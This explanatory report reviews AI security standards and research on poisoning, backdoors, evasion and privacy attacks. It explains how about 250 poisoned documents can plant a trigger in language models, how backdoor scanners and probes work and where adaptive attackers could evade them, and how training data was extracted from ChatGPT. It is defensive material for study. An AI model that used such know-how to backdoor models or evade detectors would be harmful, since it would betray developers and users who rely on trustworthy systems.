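ETSI requires technical controls that separate the environments for development and tuning, and give each person or program only the access it needs. This makes it harder for someone who breaks into the live service to reach the training data, but it doesn't stop an employee whose job involves that data. For models that customers query over the internet, ETSI also requires controls against attacks through that interface, and suggests limiting the rate of access to slow attempts to poison the model.

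### How many poisoned documents it takes

Until recently, researchers usually described poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controlled. One earlier study of language models assumed 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so if an attacker must control a fixed share of it, attacks become harder as models grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest size. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly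 through the text to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The team measured success by how much perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. A rise of 50 meant noticeably broken text, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

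Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included a backdoor for harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the team increased the clean data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, so applying the number to larger ones is extrapolation. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They confirmed the pattern for a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, but a more complex behaviour might need more documents.

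Souly and colleagues also state that they did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* incorrectly credits them with showing that these backdoors survive. In their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives another reason not to treat 250 documents as a universal threshold. In its experiments, sensitivity to poisoning depended on both model size and how far training had progressed. The experiments set the share of poisoned tokens rather than the number of poisoned documents, so they do not directly contradict Souly and colleagues.

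An attacker would also have to post more documents than the model must be trained on for the attack to work, because some never reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a way to measure this loss by following planted web content through crawling, text extraction and filtering.

### Controls that assume a fixed share

Even with these limits, the study undermines any risk assessment that rates poisoning as unlikely on the assumption that no outsider could control enough of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the training text would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. One person could hardly place that many documents in the training data, but could place 250.

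Spot checks have the same problem. If the clean documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest training set would contain about 260 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones, and would have to read about 720,000 for an even chance. Adding more clean data does not seem to help much either, nor would limiting each website to a small percentage of the text.

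Some defences are already based on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the training data. One splits the data into separate subsets, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A poisoned record can spoil only the classifier trained on its subset. To be certain of outvoting 250 poisoned records, a developer would need at least 501 classifiers, even if all the unspoiled ones agreed. A company might manage this for a small fraud detector, but it would be far too expensive for a large language model.

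Filters that check the content of each document do not depend on the share of documents that are poisoned. A filter for unreadable text might well catch the gibberish in this study, but it would be less likely to catch readable poison. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model responses that never appear in its training data, so a filter searching for those responses would find nothing.

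Provenance records are the least affected by dataset size, since a developer can look up one web address as easily in a large dataset as in a small one. EN 304 223 never mentions a share of the data, so the study gives no reason to rewrite the standard's provisions on poisoning. The study does strengthen the case for making the recommendation on addresses and dates a requirement.

### What a hash check proves

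Developers who acquire a model usually cannot inspect its training data, but they can use a cryptographic hash function to check that they received the right file. The function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Even a tiny change gives an unrelated result, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

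The X-ray company could check its borrowed image model like this:

1. The publisher runs the finished model file through SHA-256 and posts the resulting string on its website.
2. The company downloads the file, perhaps from another site that hosts a copy, and computes the hash on its own computer.
3. It compares the two strings. If they differ in any character, the file is not the one the publisher hashed, and the company does not use it.
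4. If they match, the company records the string in its inventory of assets and repeats the check before each training run and each installation.

A match proves that the file has not changed since the publisher computed the hash, but not that the model was clean at that point. If someone planted a backdoor before then, the publisher hashed the backdoored file, and every faithful copy will pass the check. The company also has to trust the web page that lists the hash, because an attacker who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature from the publisher would protect against a hijacked page, but it would not show that the model was clean either.

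EN 304 223 requires developers to publish hashes but does not explicitly require recipients to check them. Its general requirement to have tools that authenticate assets probably covers these checks.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend the same check for datasets that consist of web addresses. If the publisher of the list includes a hash of each page, a page that an attacker has replaced will fail the check. However, web pages change for innocent reasons too, so a developer that discards every mismatch will lose some good data.

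Re-running evaluations can show that a model performs worse than its publisher claims, or worse on the buyer's own data, but it will not reveal a well-made backdoor. Finding one requires methods designed to detect backdoors.

### Searching a model for backdoors

The US intelligence research agency IARPA launched its TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop such methods, and NIST ran a public leaderboard for them. The teams mainly tried weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison, but it performs much worse on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

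Methods that worked on images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues are particularly pessimistic about large language models, where the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase. They also found that models can develop exploitable weaknesses without an attacker, by learning a false shortcut such as associating cows with grass.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for backdoored language models. These models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text. It then tests suspicious phrases from that text for signs that they affect the model as a trigger would, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

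According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, finding a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner does not work on proprietary models, which rules out many of the commercial systems that organisations buy.

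Other methods can help a human tester narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger without finding the exact one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests one such method on a model that repeats a hostile phrase whenever a prompt begins with a "deployment" marker. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor.

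A backdoor detector can wrongly flag a clean model because of how the developer trained it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It flagged every backdoor in the experiments, but it also flagged two of six clean models after the researchers changed the training settings. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. Attempts to camouflage the backdoors did not affect detection, but only because they did not alter the layers where the signal was strongest. An attacker who knew how the detector worked would presumably target those layers.

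A defender can also watch for a backdoor while the model is running. Reese and colleagues tested this on 40 language models, training simple classifiers called linear probes to recognise an active backdoor from a model's internal state. They scored the probes by AUC, on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's training examples had put the malicious output directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the output could come anywhere later. An attacker can choose the harder-to-detect placement. The team trained the probes on examples that contained the trigger, which a defender would not normally have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites other work in which probes scored above 0.99 without it, though again on models that researchers had backdoored themselves.

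*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors using a common technique for speeding up language models, in which a small "draft" model guesses the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor takes over the large model, that model suddenly rejects many more guesses. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked normal. However, these backdoors fired almost every time, and one that fired only occasionally would be harder to detect. The method can also miss the attack if the draft model has the same backdoor, which could happen if both models came from the same supplier. Most false alarms came from short answers.

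There is a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring pattern in the data without some assumption about the attack. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption, for example that the model has memorised the trigger, and an adaptive attacker can try to violate it.

### Removing a backdoor or going back

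According to Reese and colleagues, removing a known backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. Existing methods reduce the threat but leave the developer unsure whether the model is clean. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but that one specialised form of adversarial training made removal more effective in the models tested and did not require knowledge of the trigger.

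The safer course is to restore a version from before the attack. For a spam filter that retrains every week, this may mean losing a few weeks of updates. The developer has to know which version predates the poison, and the dates in its data records can also help with this.

The X-ray company would have a harder time recovering, because if the borrowed image model contained a backdoor, every version of the classifier could have inherited it. The company would have no clean version of its own to restore. It would have to find another base model and train again on the six hospitals' images, provided it still had them and could trust them.

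## Measuring and improving resistance to manipulated inputs

Ordinary accuracy figures do not measure how well a model resists evasion attacks, because they come from untampered inputs. EN 304 223 requires AI systems to withstand attacks but gives no way to measure whether they do. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers measurement, but only for neural networks, so it does not apply to a fraud detector built from decision trees. GuardAI's *D5.4 Review of EU and international standards* (2026) reports that a research project collected 886 standards and selected two, both from this series, for in-depth analysis.

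### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

| Part | Subject | Type | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of methods | Technical Report | Published March 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods | International Standard | Published August 2023 |
| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft International Standard | Voting on the draft closed, April 2026 |

Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) is an overview without requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the European edition of Part 1. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to use formal methods. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a draft from December 2025, and a catalogue entry lists its latest stage as 40.60, the close of voting, on 28 April 2026.

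Part 1 defines robustness as a system's ability to keep up its performance "under any circumstances". No system could do this literally, so an assessor has to choose which circumstances to examine. ISO/IEC sort the methods for doing so into three groups:

- Statistical methods run the model on test data and calculate how its performance changes, with a stated level of confidence.
- Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a given range.
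- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. They include field trials and benchmarks.

The X-ray company from the earlier example could use all three. It could measure how much accuracy its classifier loses on noisy images. For one X-ray, it could try to prove that no brightness change of up to 1% alters the answer. It could also let radiologists in one hospital use the classifier for a month. The proof would rule out every attack within its range, including those not yet invented, but only for that X-ray. The field trial would prove nothing, but it might reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for, such as a clinic that sends its images upside down.

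Part 1 also describes a typical six-step workflow. The assessor states the robustness goals and their metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcome, interprets it and decides whether the system has met its goals. If it has not, the assessor returns to an earlier step and may, among other things, "modify or add metrics". This is sensible when the first metric was bad, but it also lets a developer replace a test that the model failed.

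ISO/IEC write that deep neural networks have "built-in malfunctions", which adversarial examples expose, and that the known defences help only to a certain degree. Four years later, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that designing a model that resists evasion and stays accurate was still an open problem.

### Local robustness

Most formal assessments start from a single input and ask how far someone can change it before the answer changes. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, within a distance r, if

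f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Here x′ is the altered input and ‖x′ − x‖ is its distance from the original. One of several ways to measure distance is to take the largest change to any single input value, so r = 0.1 means an attacker may change every value by up to 0.1. Another is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A classifier with two inputs might calculate the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 and answer "yes" if the score is positive. Its weights are w = (2, −1) and its constant is b = 0.5. For the input x = (0.4, 0.3), the score is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the answer is "yes".

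An attacker who wants a "no" should lower the first input and raise the second. Changing each by e lowers the score by 2e + e = 3e, so the score reaches zero when e is 1/3, at about (0.07, 0.63). No other combination of changes of at most e per input lowers the score more, so changing each input by less than 1/3 cannot flip the answer. With straight-line distance, the radius is 1/√5, or about 0.45, so a robustness figure means little unless the developer also states how it measured distance.

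The same arithmetic suggests why models with many inputs are easy to fool. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and the score is again 1.0. An attacker who pushes every input in the harmful direction only has to change each by 1/3,000 to cancel that score. Random changes mostly cancel each other out. They typically move the score by the size of each change times the square root of 3,000, or about 55. Each random change would therefore have to be about 1/55, roughly 55 times as large as the attacker's, to threaten the answer. A developer who tests only with random noise can greatly overestimate how well a model resists an attacker.

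Local robustness has two limits. First, it does not require the answer to be right. A classifier that rates every X-ray as normal is perfectly robust but useless. Second, as ISO/IEC point out in Part 2, a guarantee for one test sample does not extend to others. A developer cannot fix this by requiring the formula to hold for every x, because any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary between them, and a tiny change to an input next to that boundary can change the answer.

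Global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, are easier to write down when each input has a meaning. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for instance, an engineer can state which input values are valid in operation. The brightness of one pixel has no such meaning, so developers of image classifiers usually settle for local guarantees on a set of test images.

### Proving robustness with interval bounds

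In Part 2, ISO/IEC describe the classical use of formal methods as three steps. The developer first expresses the network as a mathematical model that captures all its possible behaviour, then states the requirement mathematically. Finally, a formal method checks the model against the requirement and yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

The requirement needs a domain, the set of inputs it covers. Under Part 2, clearly defined attributes shall determine the domain. For example, a face recognition developer might specify that a face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels. For a stability requirement, under which the output has to stay the same, the developer shall also state the range of outputs. The developer can use the result to compare two networks only if they perform the same task on the same domain and the criterion serves the same objective. Otherwise, a developer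 could make a weak network look strong by testing it on a narrower range of inputs.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show all three outcomes. It takes two inputs and calculates:

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂, or 0 if that is negative;
- h₂ = x₁ − x₂, or 0 if that is negative;
- score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3.

For x = (0.4, 0.3), h₁ is 0.7, h₂ is 0.1 and the score is 0.3, so the answer is "yes". Suppose the attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. The simplest formal method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

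1. x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. h₁ therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3.
3. The score cannot be lower than 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1.

Because −0.1 is negative, the method has not proved that the answer stays "yes". But no permitted input produces this score. For h₁ to be as low as 0.5, x₁ has to be 0.3, and for h₂ to be as high as 0.3, x₁ has to be 0.5. The method does not account for both units depending on the same input. The lowest score an attacker can reach is 0.1, so the network is robust even though the method did not prove it.

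With changes of up to 0.05, the same calculation gives a lowest score of 0.1, which proves robustness to those changes. With changes of up to 0.2, the input (0.4, 0.1) is a counterexample because its score is −0.1. The true robustness radius is 0.15, but interval bounds can prove robustness only for changes smaller than 0.075.

The error grows with the number of layers, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. In the example with changes of up to 0.1, the calculated range of scores is 0.7 wide and the true range is 0.4 wide, so the calculated range is 1.75 times too wide. If ten layers in a row each widened the range by that factor, the final range would be about 270 times too wide, which is too wide to prove anything. Wider layers also increase the error, since each unit combines more quantities that the method wrongly treats as independent.

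A solver can avoid the error by treating each hidden unit as two cases, one where it is at 0 and one where it is not. Within each combination of cases, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check exactly. In the example with changes of up to 0.1, only h₂ can reach 0, so there are two cases and the solver quickly finds the true lowest score. A network with 300 units that could each fall into either case could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Solvers can skip most of them, but the work still tends to grow very quickly with the network's size.

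Vassilev and colleagues trace the field's progress from Reluplex, a solver for small networks, to AI2, which used a more general form of interval reasoning and was the first method to handle the convolutional networks common in image recognition. Later systems such as DeepPoly and ReluVal work on larger networks, but the taxonomy still lists scale, the computation required and the limited range of mathematical operations supported as obstacles. ISO/IEC also acknowledge problems of scale in Part 2, but say that formal methods apply to all types of neural network. That is true in principle, though a company with a large model may find that no available tool can finish the proof.

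Accuracy falls when a developer chooses a smaller network or trains it in a special way to make a proof feasible, not because of verification itself, which leaves the model unchanged. The proof applies only to the exact network analysed. If an engineer later converts the model to less precise arithmetic to run it on cheaper hardware, its answers may change slightly and the developer has to check the result again. The draft of Part 3 has a separate clause on such conversions.

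### Adversarial training

An attacker who knows the model can work out which changes to try by computing the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the model's error. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had fooled spam filters with altered messages by 2004, and in 2013 two teams independently found that gradients provide an efficient way to attack neural networks.

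The Fast Gradient Sign Method changes every input value by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error, in a single step. For the linear classifier above, this is the best possible attack. Neural networks are not linear, so one long step can miss the best attack. Projected Gradient Descent takes many short steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and pulls the input back whenever it goes beyond the permitted distance.

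Attackers who can only send queries can still estimate the gradient from the scores a model returns, or attack a substitute model of their own and hope the same input fools the target, which it often does. Even if they see only the final answer, they can search along the boundary between two answers. So when the X-ray company replaces exact scores with "high", "medium" and "low", it slows these attackers but does not stop them.

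Adversarial training uses these attacks to improve the model. For each batch of training examples, the developer:

1. runs an attack such as Projected Gradient Descent to find changes that raise the model's error the most;
2. keeps the correct labels on the altered examples;
3. adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on them.

In mathematical terms, the developer chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

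max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r,

where L measures the error and y is the correct label. The attack supplies an approximate answer to the inner problem, finding the worst δ, and ordinary training then deals with the outer one. A weak attack finds a δ that is far from the worst, and the model learns to resist only that. This is why, as Vassilev and colleagues note, stronger attacks during training produce more resilient models.

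With a ten-step attack, the search adds ten passes through the model for every batch, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. The method doesn't slow the model down after training, which makes it attractive for systems that have to answer quickly.

Adversarial training usually also lowers accuracy on normal inputs. One possible explanation, mentioned by Vassilev and colleagues, is that models rely on patterns that people do not perceive but that help predict the right answer. A tiny change to an input can erase or reverse such a pattern. If adversarial training makes the model ignore these patterns, the model becomes harder to fool but loses useful information. The X-ray classifier, for example, might stop using the faint signs that reveal a small collapse.

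Adversarial training reduces the damage from attacks the developer tried, but it does not prove that the model will resist others. A better search may still find an adversarial example within the same distance of the original input. The training also covers only the kind of change the developer chose, so a model trained on small changes in brightness may still fail on a rotated image.

### Randomized smoothing

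Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. It requires no analysis of the network's internal structure. The noise follows a normal distribution, and the standard deviation, σ, sets its strength.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Nobody can then change the smoothed classifier's answer by moving the input less than a straight-line distance of

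R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because an attacker who changes the input only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the probabilities cannot change abruptly. In the worst case, a shift of 0.64 lowers p_A from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises p_B from 0.1 to 0.5, so the original answer remains the most likely after any smaller shift.

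Stronger noise increases the radius only if the classifier can still classify the noisy inputs reliably. At σ = 1.0 and the same probabilities, R would double to 1.28. But if the extra noise lowered p_A to 0.6 and raised p_B to 0.4, R would shrink to about 0.25. Noise also reduces accuracy because it hides fine detail along with an attacker's changes.

The developer has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the developer wants 99.9% confidence. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the developer can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies the radius rises to about 1.91, an increase of little more than half for a hundred times the computing. If the copies disagree too much, the method gives no guarantee for that input.

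Unlike adversarial training, smoothing takes a lot of computation every time someone uses the model. Processing a thousand copies of each X-ray may be acceptable in a hospital that handles a few hundred images a day, but hardly for a camera that must process 30 images a second. However, the method works with large models. Vassilev and colleagues report that it provides provable robustness even for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, though typically for only some of the test images. Newer versions first use a separate model to remove the noise from each copy, so that a standard classifier can handle it.

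A radius of 0.64 limits the change to the image as a whole. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only 0.0016, less than half of one of the 255 steps in which a computer normally stores brightness.

### Adaptive attacks

Many published defences worked only until someone designed an adaptive attack against them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, others failed against stronger general attacks, as defensive distillation did against Carlini and Wagner's.

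Defenses commonly hid the gradient instead of removing the weakness. If the developer of the linear classifier rounds both inputs to the nearest tenth before calculating the score, very small changes to an input have no effect. The gradient is then zero, so a standard attack can't use it to choose which way to change the input. In a test with that attack, the classifier would look almost impossible to fool.

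An adaptive attacker calculates the gradient as if the rounding were not there, and again learns to lower the first input and raise the second. Changing each by 0.4 produces the input (0, 0.7), which rounding does not alter, and a score of −0.2. This change is only slightly larger than the original 1/3. The Obfuscated Gradients attack used the same idea to defeat several real defences. It ran the defended model normally to get its answer, but replaced the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

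Detectors have a similar problem. By comparing the classifier's score for each image with its score for a slightly blurred copy, the X-ray company would catch an attacker who targets only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the check can search for a change that lowers both scores equally, which keeps the difference small. This is harder and may require a larger change to the image, but the company cannot assume that the attacker will fail.

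Some test results suggest that the test itself is faulty. An attacker who knows the whole model can do everything that an attacker with query access can, so if the query attack succeeds more often, the full-knowledge attack was not working properly. Projected Gradient Descent should likewise succeed at least as often as a single-step attack. An attacker who may change every pixel without limit should always succeed, because they could replace the picture with one of something else. If a defence appears to withstand even this, it has probably only stopped the test from working properly.

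Tramèr and colleagues recommend that researchers design a separate adaptive attack for each new defence. The result then depends on the attacker's skill, so two laboratories could test the same model and report very different success rates. This is a problem for a standard, which is supposed to give repeatable results. Proofs avoid this problem because a valid certificate holds against every attack within its radius, however much the attacker knows about the defence.

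### The statistical tests in the draft of Part 3

Statistical tests can cover much more varied conditions than a proof around a single image. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 gives two main ways to run them. Developers can compare performance under normal and unusual conditions and measure the drop. They can also apply a specific change to many inputs, such as swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and count how often the model fails. The draft requires developers to test perturbations separately, where possible, and in meaningful combinations. It also requires them to repeat the assessment during operation, as often as the risk warrants.

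Such tests measure resistance to accidents better than resistance to attacks. If a developer tries 3,000 randomly altered images and the model gets all of them right, the developer can be 95% confident that random changes of this kind cause errors less than once in 1,000 times. That might be good enough for accidental changes, such as those caused by dust on a scanner. An attacker, however, searches for the rare image that the model gets wrong and then uses it every time. ISO/IEC acknowledge that statistical methods are "not sound", in the technical sense that they provide no guarantee.

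The draft counts resistance to adversarial examples as part of robustness but devotes only one short paragraph to measuring it. The developer can set a maximum change to the inputs, alter them with a method such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method or Projected Gradient Descent, and calculate the share that the model misclassifies. The draft treats these methods as alternatives, even though a model can withstand the first, which takes a single step, and fail badly against the second, which takes repeated steps. The paragraph also does not call for an adaptive attack.

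Developers also choose their own pass threshold. They have to set and justify it before the assessment, which partly closes the loophole in Part 1's workflow. But a developer that sets no threshold at the start of a project can set one during development, after measuring a baseline, when it might already know what the model can achieve. If the measured drop is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% on normal images to 60% under attack. A developer with a threshold of 40 percentage points could call it robust, while one with a threshold of 10 could not.

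CEN and CENELEC seem to take attackers more seriously in the draft prEN 18282. The clause on adversarial testing has separate headings for choosing the relevant attacks and for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. A supplier that has to justify assuming attackers know nothing about its defence will find it harder to rely on an old attack in its tests.

### Whether small pixel changes are the right test

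Critics object that real attackers rarely bother with tiny, carefully calculated changes. The best evidence is a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, which Vassilev and colleagues summarise, of a commercial phishing-page detector. The detector passed images to human analysts when it was unsure. Among 4,600 such images, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring. Similarly, US prosecutors said that a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past an identity check in 2022.

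These changes are very large by the measures above. A black sticker of 20 by 20 pixels on a white part of a colour image changes the image by a straight-line distance of about 35, more than 50 times the certified radius of 0.64. A certificate for that radius therefore gives no protection against the sticker. In some fields, pixel-style distances make little sense. A malware author, for example, has to keep the program working but doesn't have to keep the file similar to the original, and can add a lot of harmless material to it.

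The phishing study shows that attackers use simple methods, but it cannot show how rare sophisticated ones are. The analysts saw only images about which the detector was uncertain, so the 100 in the study could not have included an optimised attack that made the detector confidently accept a phishing page.

Keeping changes small also matters more in some attacks than in others. A phishing page does not need to match any particular image, as long as victims still believe it. Someone who alters an X-ray must keep it looking like the original, because a radiologist will eventually read it and an obvious alteration would expose the fraud. The same applies to any system in which a person also looks at the model's input.

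Defenders of small-change tests can add that they are a useful minimum. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails at a small radius will also fail at a larger one. But critics are right that a good result on small changes is poor evidence of resistance to cropping, stickers or wigs. Developers who test a phishing detector only against changes within a pixel radius are using the wrong test.

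The developer can also define local robustness without pixel distances, by replacing "every x′ within distance r" with any set of changes that it can describe exactly. In ISO/IEC's example, the network must still recognise a car in a photograph after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A tester could try this in steps of a tenth of a degree with only 101 images, but that would not prove that the network recognises the car at the angles in between. For the phishing detector, the set might include crops of up to a fifth of the page, several strengths of blur and a mask over the company logo. The developer would have to take that list from its threat analysis and extend it whenever the analysts find a new trick.

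## Limiting what a model reveals about its training data

A model can reveal its training data even when every answer it gives is correct. In a confidentiality attack, the attacker often only sends queries and studies the answers, so the defences against manipulated inputs help little. The main defences are to reveal less in each answer, keep less data, and train the model so that no single record affects it much.

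### How the attacks work

In membership inference, a small error on a record is only weak evidence that the model trained on it, because some records are easy for any model. Stronger attacks compare the target model with reference models that the attacker trains on similar data, some with the record and some without it. Suppose the X-ray company's classifier has an error of 0.20 on one patient's image. If the reference models average 0.60 without that image and 0.20 with it, the patient was probably in the training set. If they average 0.20 either way, the classifier's low error doesn't help the attacker tell whether the patient was in the training set.

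To use membership inference, an attacker must already have the record or something close to it. The attacker learns only whether the record was in the training data, which is nearly harmless if the data are a general collection of chest X-rays rather than a study of one disease.

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. With a face recognition model, the attacker might start from a grey image and adjust it step by step to raise the model's score for one named person. This can produce a blurred but recognisable likeness. The same attack on the X-ray classifier would produce an image of a typical collapsed lung and identify nobody, because that class contains many patients. Inversion is therefore most dangerous when each class represents one person.

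Generative models can reproduce training data word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually began producing other text, some of it memorised. The team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data with about $200 worth of queries.

Model extraction copies the model itself. The linear classifier from the previous section, with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, shows how. An attacker who can see scores sends three inputs:

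1. (0, 0) returns 0.5, which is the constant.
2. (1, 0) returns 2.5, so the first weight is 2.
3. (0, 1) returns −0.5, so the second weight is −1.

An attacker can copy a linear classifier with 3,000 inputs exactly using 3,001 queries. Neural networks are much harder to copy exactly, but an attacker can collect many answers and train an imitation on them. Attackers can also recover parts of a large model exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole last layer of two smaller OpenAI models for less than $20. A stolen copy makes other attacks easier, because the attacker can query it without limits and compute gradients on it.

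### What the standards ask for

EN 304 223 addresses confidentiality in several provisions, including these:

| Measure | Provision | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Cover model inversion and membership inference in threat modelling | 5.1.3-1 | should |
| Protect confidential training data and model weights in proportion to the risk | 5.2.1-4.2 | shall |
| Apply controls against attacks through an interface offered to outsiders | 5.2.2-2 | shall |
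| Check that outputs do not let users reverse engineer the model or its training data | 5.2.5-4 | should |
| Securely delete data and settings when retiring a model | 5.5.1-2 | shall |

The query rate limit that ETSI suggests under provision 5.2.2-2 works best against extraction, which needs many queries. At 100 queries a day, copying the classifier with 3,000 inputs would take a month, although an attacker with ten accounts could finish in about three days. Membership inference may need only one query to the target model for each person, so a rate limit hardly affects an attacker targeting a single acquaintance. The provision covers only interfaces that a developer offers to external customers or collaborators. If the X-ray company installed its classifier on a hospital's own computers, it could argue that the provision did not apply.

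The check on outputs in 5.2.5-4 addresses the leak more directly, but it is only a recommendation, and ETSI sets no measure of how much an output may reveal. Developers usually round scores or leave them out, which again only slows attackers. Attackers who see only the final answers can still measure how much they must alter a record before the answer changes, and training records tend to need larger alterations. Users can also get around a filter that blocks exact copies of training text by asking for the passage in capital letters.

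CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 defines a confidentiality attack broadly enough to include directly copying a model file and stealing system prompts, the instructions a developer writes to steer a chatbot. The definition's cross-reference for membership inference leads to the general definition of "inference" as reasoning from premises, which doesn't help a provider. Clause 10.4 applies the five headings from "prevent" to "control" in about three pages, and a separate clause covers confidentiality testing in about one page.

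The international text on this subject is ISO/IEC 27091, from the same subcommittee as ISO/IEC 27090. National bodies had until the end of February 2026 to vote on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2025). The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity and Privacy — Artificial Intelligence — Privacy protection*, reached the formal approval stage on 13 July 2026. It gives organisations of any type and size guidance on finding, evaluating and treating privacy risks throughout an AI system's life. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, one clause of the earlier draft covers attacks such as membership inference, training data extraction and model inversion. The controls it recommends are generic: limiting access, filtering inputs and outputs, and replacing or removing identifying information.

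ISO27001security complains that the draft does not deal adequately with people who withdraw their consent and insist on deletion. These requests are technically hard to meet because deleting a record does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The developer can retrain the model without the record, which is expensive, or try to remove the record's influence from the existing model, which is difficult to verify.

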